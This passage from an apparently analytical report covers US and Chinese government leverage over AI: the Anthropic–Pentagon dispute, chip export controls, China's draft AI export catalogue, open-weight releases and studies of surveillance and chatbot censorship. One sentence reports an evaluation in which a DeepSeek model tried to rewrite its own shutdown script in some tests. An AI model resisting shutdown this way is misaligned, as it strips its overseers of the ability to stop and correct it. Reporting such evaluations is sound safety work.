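On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials would have up to 30 days before public release to look for national security risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that Trump had backed out of signing another, apparently stronger, order a few weeks earlier.

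After 12 June, AI companies probably felt less free to decline the voluntary review. They could see that the government was able to shut down a finished product on a Friday afternoon without giving detailed reasons. Submitting a model early would have seemed an easy way to avoid that, even to a company that thought the review pointless.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page accord asks for more general promises and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord leaves room for later laws. Amodei signed but told reporters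 it was only "a start".

| Step in 2026 | Can a company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause in Pentagon contracts, January | Yes, by giving up the contract |
| Ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, February | No, until Judge Lin blocked it |
| Supply chain label under the 2018 law, March | No; contractors must keep Claude out of the systems it covers |
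| Review of advanced models before release, 2 June | Yes |
| Order on foreign nationals, 12 June | No |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6, June | Yes, as far as is publicly known |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Yes |

China requires a company to register a chatbot before offering it to the public. The American review imposes no such requirement, and the government has shown little interest in what models write about politics. The accord also suggests that the government has no strong desire for control, since it leaves companies to regulate themselves. Trump did not use it to exclude his critics either, as Amodei, who is one of them, signed the same document as everyone else.

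### Proposals for public ownership

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the review order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares instead of cash. A public fund would hold the shares, and ordinary Americans would get voting rights, seats on company boards and dividends. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and told reporters that this would make Americans partners in the AI revolution.

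Some of the pressure came from the industry itself. Altman had been privately promoting a government stake before Sanders spoke, and in April he outlined a public wealth fund. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that its American rivals do the same. At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American, and a 50% stake would be worth about $1,250 per American. These are paper values, and Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026, so dividends could be years away. He worries that taxpayers would really be bailing out unprofitable companies.

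Sanders argues mainly from fairness, since he wants the wealth that AI creates to improve everyone's life. The argument for voting rights is also about power, because a few executives now decide which military uses to allow and when to release a dangerous model, and the public can't remove them. Hegseth made a similar complaint about "unelected tech executives", but he wanted the President and the armed forces to make those decisions.

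Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, proposes a different kind of public ownership. His essay *AI and Trust* (2023) calls for public models, built by universities, non-profit groups or governments, that are politically accountable and available to everyone. They would compete with corporate AI, so the state would not need to take over any company. In 2025, Switzerland released Apertus, an open-weight model of roughly this kind. Such a model makes exclusive control harder, though a government would have to spend heavily to keep it close to the best private ones.

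Opponents fear that ownership would give the state too much power over companies and citizens. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, responded to Sanders that nationalization would speed up a fusion of government and business. In his view, America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style "social credit system". Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, has argued since his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. A state that owned the leading laboratories would instead choose which experiments took place.

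The Anthropic dispute strengthens the opponents' case against shares that carry votes. If the government had controlled half of Anthropic's votes in February 2026, the government's directors could have pressed the company to drop its two restrictions. Hegseth might not have needed a supply chain label, and there might have been no lawsuit. A state shareholder might also favour its own company when awarding contracts or reviewing new models. The kind of fund that Kalash recommends, with little or no voting power, would avoid most of these problems, though officials would still gain financially when the companies in it did well.

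Trump, Sanders and Altman all talked mainly about sharing money, which fits the revenue motive, and none of these proposals looks like a plan to use AI against opponents. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in better relations with its regulator. Trump generally likes such deals: the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that his administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel and several mining firms.

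### What courts and markets prevented

Judge Lin's orders stopped the boycott, the most damaging part of the campaign against Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were afraid or unsure about dealing with it, and one partner had already switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Lin found that no law allowed Hegseth to order the boycott. She did not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

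The appeals court gave Anthropic much less protection, declining on 8 April to suspend the second label while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. The judges also saw some evidence that Anthropic had gained commercially from its refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

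Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. By May its sales were running at nearly $47 billion a year, while the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of that. The Pentagon could seriously threaten Anthropic only by involving other companies, and Lin ruled that out. A young company that sold mainly to the armed forces would have had to give in long before a judge heard its case.

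Competition helped the government too. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which gave it less reason to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to cooperate. If only one company could have built models like Anthropic's, the government would have been under far more pressure to take control of it.

A president would need Congress's authorization to seize an AI company outright. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over steel mills whose workers were about to strike. The Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress could authorize the seizure of an AI company, as Sanders's bill would do for shares.

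The closest Chinese parallel is the treatment of Jack Ma, whose company lost a huge share sale ten days after he criticized regulators. The US government punished Anthropic faster, a day after Amodei's statement, and its officials were much more open about their anger. Both governments already had a policy dispute with the company before the offending remarks. The clearest difference is that Anthropic sued the government, kept criticizing it and won a ruling that the Pentagon had acted illegally, while Ma largely vanished from public life.

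Courts are less help to AI companies when officials make requests instead of giving orders. OpenAI agreed to officials' request to delay GPT-5.6, so a judge had no order to review.

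## Which countries are given AI and which are refused

When Washington or Beijing refuses to supply a foreign government with AI, that government can rarely challenge the decision in court, as Anthropic did. Officials are therefore freer to play favourites abroad than at home, which makes dealings between states the most direct test of the reward-and-punish claim. The largest decisions are also public, so outsiders can check whether chips went to friends, to safe users or to whoever offered the most in return.

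### American chips for China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines needed to make them, and it intended to grant few. The limits depended on a chip's performance, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. The Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within them. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes as critical for AI.

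Those rules fit the security motive well. They allowed sales of weaker chips, and they applied to Chinese hospitals much as they did to weapons laboratories, because officials doubted they could tell where a chip would end up.

The pattern changed in 2025. In April the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20 as well, but in July it told Nvidia it would grant them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China resumed sales of rare earth magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, whose performance is about three times the limit set in 2023, in return for 25% of the revenue.

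Between April and December, the price of access changed and Beijing became more willing to use its own exports as a weapon, but China did not become a safer customer or a closer friend. Washington still held back Nvidia's newest chips for security reasons, and Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, notes that China still cannot buy the most advanced ones. Washington had become willing to trade access to less advanced chips.

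Other export controls have followed a similar course. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Ten days later, China announced new controls on rare earths, as Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The governments then suspended both measures for a year. In June 2026 the department held off blacklisting more than a hundred Chinese companies, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's weekly trade bulletin. But an August issue of the bulletin reported that American licensing for China had become stricter during 2025, so the bargaining did not relax controls across the board.

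### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted all countries into three groups.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 chips per country over three years, with ways to obtain more |
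| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others, mostly under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The tiers match America's alliances poorly. Nineteen of the country's 31 NATO allies were in the second tier, with the same limit as countries that had no defence treaty with Washington. The first tier included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which the United States does not formally recognize but which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

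Risk explains the sorting better, although not completely. The Biden administration favoured countries with strict export controls of their own, where chips were less likely to reach China through a middleman. A second-tier government could roughly double its limit by signing an agreement to bring its controls into line with American ones. This rewarded cooperation, but specifically cooperation in keeping chips from China. Risk does not easily explain why Spain was in the first tier and Portugal in the second. Goods also move freely within the European Union, so different rules for first-tier and second-tier members would have been difficult to enforce.

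The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status.

### The price of chips in the Gulf

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of that announcement. The Saudis promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a new state-backed AI company. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for an enormous data centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.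 G42 alone would have received 300,000 chips in three years, six times the limit the tier system had set for the whole country.

American officials held back the chip licences for months while they pressed the UAE to make investments it had promised. According to Bloomberg, the first approvals, in October 2025, were for American operators and matched Emirati investment in the United States dollar for dollar. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements.

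The Gulf states stood out for their cheap energy and the large sums they could spend, which explain these choices better than loyalty to Washington does. Both are important American partners, but neither has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, and neither joined the sanctions on Russia. G42 had also used Chinese equipment. It agreed to remove that equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This made it a safer customer, but hardly safer than one in Poland or Portugal.

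Some of that money went to a business part-owned by President Trump's family. In May 2025, the month of the chip agreement, the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial announced that an Emirati state-backed fund would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The New York Times examined both deals and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. If there had been such an exchange, access to AI would have served a ruler's private interests, but the UAE would have obtained it with money rather than political support.

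Trump's July 2025 executive order promoting exports of American AI has a broader commercial purpose. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular foreign markets, with help from government lenders. Like the Chinese "stack", such a package makes it harder for customers to change supplier. The order presents this as a way to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so the programme is meant to replace that dependence with dependence on the United States. It also requires every export to comply with American controls, so Washington can refuse later shipments to a government that has displeased it.

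### What China proposed in October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries published their own proposal on 16 October 2026. *Announcement No. 48* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026) is a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Exports of 14 would be banned and exports of the other 26 would need a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

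Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, gives the main criteria for AI:

| | Banned from export | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law | Models trained on "important data", or that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable |
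| Agents | High-performing agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set limits, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or using at least 200 outside tools |
| Hacking | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps people find software flaws |
| Hardware | No AI chips or computing clusters | Some chip designs and high-speed links between chips |

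A model needs to meet only one of the four criteria to require a licence. The limit on parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, will often matter sooner than the limit on training. A common rule of thumb puts the operations used in training at six times the number of active parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. Many large models use only a small part of themselves for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but activates 50 billion of them at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

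6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

That is less than a tenth of the training limit, yet the model would need a licence because of its size. Rong lists three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below that size but ranks in the top ten.

The ranking criterion suggests that the draft is partly meant to protect a national advantage, since a model's value as an advantage falls when ten foreign models overtake it but its ability to help a terrorist does not. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. When China added battery manufacturing methods to the same catalogue in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign that China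 was confident of leading the world in them. The danger of misuse better explains the ban on AI that writes malicious code, so the draft seems to be motivated by both security and a wish to protect Chinese industry.

### The exemptions

In its accompanying answers to reporters (October 2026), the ministry says the rules would still let foreigners use restricted models through apps, websites and application programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but the Chinese company could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud.

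A state that wanted to use access to reward and punish would choose this, because online customers are the easiest to cut off. A government interested only in revenue would choose it too, because online sales earn money without giving away the technology. The American order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was stricter in this respect, since it blocked foreigners from using the models even online.

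The draft's treatment of open-weight models is evidence against the suspicion that the government wants to keep foreign users dependent. The draft excludes anything that companies have already released openly, and Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 AI, Biomedicine and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. A government seeking dependence would probably not make it this easy to give foreign users permanent copies. ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private, would qualify for neither, so the rules would most heavily restrict models that their owners were not sharing anyway.

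China's draft names no country to favour or exclude, and the ministry says it is not aimed at any. *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* (2026), by an online commentator linked to the state broadcaster, emphasises this, contrasting China's technical criteria with the American tier system and with Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to China, because the United States had dropped the tiers seventeen months earlier and Amodei does not speak for its government. The American rule also used technical criteria. It controlled the weights of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, much as the Chinese draft does.

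The ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports among members of WAICO, China's world AI organization, if the exports serve training, technology sharing or common rules. This is the closest the draft comes to rewarding a group of countries. Any sovereign state may join, so the promise is less selective than it sounds, and the ministry has not explained what the extra help would be. A dispute between China and a member would better show whether politics affects licensing. Indonesia, a founder, has clashed with China over fishing near the Natuna Islands. If licences for exports to Indonesia slowed down after another clash, while those for members not in dispute with China did not, politics would be the likely reason.

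Officials could discriminate without writing it into the rules, because a licence requirement lets them decide each case. They are already gathering the information they would need. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control. The registration form covers the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that unfinished exports also require registration.

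Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Until it does, companies must register but do not need the new licences. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week of the announcement, so registration does not seem to be much of an obstacle.

### Stricter options that Beijing considered

The October draft was milder than some ideas officials had discussed in private. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, summarizes a Reuters report of 7 July that the limits might cover both open-weight and private models.

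The timing suggests possible motives. On 12 June the United States had shut foreigners out of two of Anthropic's models. RANE also notes that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was by then almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Chinese officials therefore had an American example to follow and a dangerous Chinese model to worry about. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes the aim as preventing the West from acquiring the technology. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted by Chan, sees the October draft partly as a response to Western countries' demands for technological sovereignty.

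None of these accounts mentions a plan to supply friendly countries with the models Beijing would withhold from others. Keeping the best models inside China would have shut out Russia and Pakistan as well as the United States. That would be a step towards exclusive control but would leave Beijing with less to offer friendly countries.

### Two years of open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and those of R1, the model that made the company famous, a month later. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others have since released many more open-weight models, and the best ones now come from China. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

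Chinese companies' open release of their models is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that China wants exclusive control of AI. The state could have stopped these releases, and it had good reason to notice them after R1 alarmed American investors in January 2025. Xi invited DeepSeek's founder to a prominent meeting the next month. Copies of the models now run in countries that Beijing is on bad terms with, including the United States. Beijing can't use access to these models as a reward when other countries already have them.

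One of two good replies comes from the consultant Kendra Schaefer, who argues that free models can still make their users dependent on Chinese technology. Lutnick's reason for selling American chips to China is similar. If Beijing withheld the next version of Qwen from a hospital that relied on it, the hospital would lose little at first because the old version would still work, but it would lose more each year as that version fell further behind. This gives Beijing some influence over users who have no good alternative, and American companies are keen to provide one.

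The other reply is that China gives up little by sharing its models openly while American companies have the best ones, and that it would stop as soon as it took the lead.

DeepSeek provided some support for this second reply on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page policy on the risks of its models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company would in future approve a model separately for online use and for download. Guancha's *DeepSeek States for the First Time When It Will Not Open-Source* (2026) describes the three levels that decide whether it releases the weights:

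- **L1:** the model is less capable than the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after routine checks.
- **L2:** it equals or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the world's leading models, and DeepSeek must first study how close it comes to certain unacceptable dangers.
- **L3:** it equals or beats the leading models, and DeepSeek will not release the weights unless that study shows a sufficient margin of safety.

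The company would rate each model for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would become more cautious as it caught up with American companies, so it may indeed have been most open while it was behind. But its reason for caution applies to every user. People who download the weights don't get the safety filters on DeepSeek's servers, and those filters seem to matter. In a November evaluation by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

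A company that withheld a model on these grounds would also withhold it from Chinese downloaders. The policy is also DeepSeek's, not the government's, and it may not be settled. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from the company's website.

The two years of releases are therefore strong evidence that China has not been seeking exclusive control. They are weaker evidence of what China would do with a clear lead, which it has not had.

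### Punishment with other goods

Both governments openly punish other countries, but so far they have mostly used means other than AI. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro as one reason. The next month he doubled the tariff on many Indian goods to 50% because India was buying Russian oil. Neither Brazil nor India is known to have lost access to American chips or models over these disputes. This isn't conclusive, but only because American law keeps individual export licences confidential and a refusal might never become public.

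On 22 June 2026 China barred sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes, to ten American organizations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A week later, China's commerce ministry added 20 Japanese organizations, which it accused of strengthening Japan's armed forces (MOFCOM, 2026). On 24 July it added 14 from the European Union, and CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* reports that it described this as a response to an EU decision against Chinese organizations. The Japanese listings may have been about security, but the European ones were retaliation by China's own account. China could also have told its AI companies to cut off customers in the EU, but there is no sign that it did.

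Economists have measured the size of such favours and punishments where politics is the likely cause. In *Paying a Visit* (2013), Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann tested whether countries exported less to China than expected after their leaders met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader whom Beijing regards as a separatist. They studied exports from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

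Exports to China fell by roughly 8% to 17% after such a meeting, depending on the estimation method. Machinery and transport equipment accounted for most of the loss. The effect appeared only under Hu Jintao, who became China's leader in 2002, and disappeared by the second year after the meeting. Governments that already have poor relations with China may be more willing to receive the Dalai Lama, which could distort the result. To allow for this, Fuchs and Klann also predicted meetings from the number of Tibet support groups in each country and from the Dalai Lama's travels.

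Democracies pay for political support too. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) examines American aid to developing countries that held one of the ten temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. Members serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again. American aid rose by 59% while a country was on the council, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. The increase was about $45 million in years when the council made especially important decisions, judged by how often The New York Times mentioned the council. Aid fell back almost as soon as the term ended.

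This study separates favours from security unusually well, because joining the council makes a country's vote more valuable without making the country poorer or a safer ally. Aid rises when the country joins and falls when it leaves. Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether new members receive more chip licences, cheap computing time or training places, and lose them two years later. The pattern would probably be hard to see in chips, because a data centre takes years to plan and keeps working after the council term ends. Online access and training places are closer to aid, since a government can stop them within days.

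The Chinese trade study also suggests why cutting off AI might hurt the state that does it. A Chinese company that stops buying German machines can often get similar ones from Japan, so Beijing can punish Germany for a year at a modest cost to itself. A supplier that cuts off a customer's AI does more damage, but it also gives every other customer a reason to find a second source. Because American and Chinese companies compete for the same markets, and free models are available to both sides' customers, a state that often used the threat would soon have fewer customers who depended on its AI.

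## What statistical studies, model tests and surveys show

Governments publish their aid budgets, which let economists measure what a Security Council seat is worth, but none publishes a list of who has lost access to a frontier model. Researchers have instead studied activities that leave better records: police purchases, surveillance companies' exports and the topics chatbots refuse to discuss.

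### What Chinese police buy after protests

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether local police in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology works. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles. They also searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

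They compared each prefecture, a large district usually centred on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary figures, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 such contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

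This comparison alone cannot show that unrest caused the purchases. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect protests but is not affected by police budgets. A thunderstorm, for example, may keep protesters at home. If police buy more AI after a quarter in which the weather favoured protest, unrest is probably the reason. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. Weather predicted unrest poorly by itself and was useful only when combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day.

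This method gave a larger effect on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the algorithm divides the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred random divisions was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. Bad weather could also affect police spending by harming the local economy, though controlling for local income and government revenue barely changed the result. The study is therefore good evidence that unrest increases purchases, but weaker evidence of how much.

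Measuring whether the technology reduces unrest is harder, because police buy most of it in places where people already protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether good protest weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. But the estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in its simplest version the margin of error extends almost to zero.

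Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is modest evidence for the theory that automation lets a ruler depend on fewer people.

The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest, a company produced about ten (49%) more software products than it otherwise would have. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give developers access to huge collections of government images, which they can use to improve other products.

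These results have weak points. Beraja and colleagues compared security contracts with other government contracts from the same places, and the gain was again about ten products. When they adjusted for company size and contract value, it fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant. The program that sorted software into government and commercial products was right only about 72% of the time.

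All this fits the regime-survival motive, but the contracts could also be rewards for political connections, since only 14% of the 7,837 facial recognition companies received one. The study does not test whether politically connected owners won more contracts than equally capable rivals, because it compares companies before and after a contract, not by their owners' politics. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI. Their data end in 2020, before today's chatbots. Gomes's 2026 simulation of the same cycle between surveillance and innovation develops the theory but does not test it on later purchases.

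### Who buys surveillance technology abroad

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists then collected international deals made between 2008 and 2021 in facial recognition and related technology, mostly from company announcements and news reports. Among the hundred largest economies, China made 238 sales to 83 countries and the United States made 211 to 57.

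| Average number of deals per buying country | 48 strong democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance technology as weak democracies and autocracies, largely because they are richer. The groups differed more in where they bought it. China accounted for 26% of the deals made by weak democracies and autocracies but 9% of those made by strong democracies.

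Geography and wealth might explain this, so Beraja and colleagues allowed for distance and the size of each economy, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products such as robots. China was still about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. None of its other advanced exports showed this pattern. American sales showed no detectable difference between the two groups over the whole period, but favoured strong democracies up to 2017.

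When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. Strong democracies did not react this way, and American sales did not rise with unrest. However, the study's measure of unrest is very broad, counting sanctions, investigations and official disapproval as well as protests and violence.

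Countries that bought surveillance AI from China in years of high unrest also tended to see their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government tightening control both buys surveillance and weakens elections, and they do not argue that the technology caused the decline. Weak democracies and autocracies that bought American technology in such years saw a similar decline, although that estimate is less certain. Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. This comparison rests on very few cases, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

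This pattern of sales could arise because autocrats prefer products that Chinese police have already used against protests, or because Beijing subsidizes sales to governments it wants to support. The data cannot directly separate these explanations. Countries that receive Chinese aid would be obvious candidates for subsidized sales, but they were no more likely to buy. This is only slight evidence against the second explanation, because aid is a rough guide to which governments Beijing wants to support.

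Together, the two studies show that governments use AI against dissent and that some buy more of it when unrest rises. They cannot show that any government plans exclusive control of frontier AI. Facial recognition is a poor proxy for frontier AI because companies in 36 countries were exporting surveillance AI, so a customer in a dispute with Beijing could buy elsewhere.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

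Tests of language models concern technology much closer to the frontier. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer differently each time.

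When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, among the Chinese models BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, not counting refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

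Some of these models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June of that year. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

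| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

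Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organizing people or only expressing an opinion. Organizing affected the Chinese models' refusal rates more than opposition did. The models refused 54% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests to criticize it without organizing anyone. They refused requests to mobilize people against the government most often, at 66%.

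Refusals to help with pro-government mobilization are strong evidence for the regime-survival motive over the reward-and-punish motive. A system meant to reward loyalty would help a user plan a rally in support of the government. A government that fears any crowd might prefer that nobody organize one, because it cannot be sure what the crowd will demand. But opposing the government raised the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points, so political loyalty also affected the answers.

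Neither study varied who was asking. To test for selective access, researchers could send identical questions from accounts that identified their users as Party officials, ordinary citizens or known critics, and see whether the critics got worse answers. They could also watch for account closures. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Chinese services could block a single answer, end a whole conversation or act against an account, but they did not measure how often this happened. Closing the account of someone who repeatedly asks about banned subjects would punish that person by withdrawing AI. But if a loyal official who asked the same questions also lost access, the rule would still depend on what users ask rather than on their loyalty.

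Russian models, like Chinese ones, have political gaps. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when asked in Russian about political figures. Some refusals occurred because a model did not recognize the person, so the rates do not directly measure censorship.

### Separating state rules from training data

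A Chinese model could avoid a subject because the law requires it or because its training data rarely mentions the subject. Censors have spent decades removing reports of protests from the Chinese internet, so even developers who followed no content rules would train on a distorted record. Researchers have used several comparisons to tell these causes apart.

Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that training text is not the whole explanation, because if it were, a model should be much more evasive in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that China's censored search engines cover freely. It would not have narrowed if Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious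 about everything.

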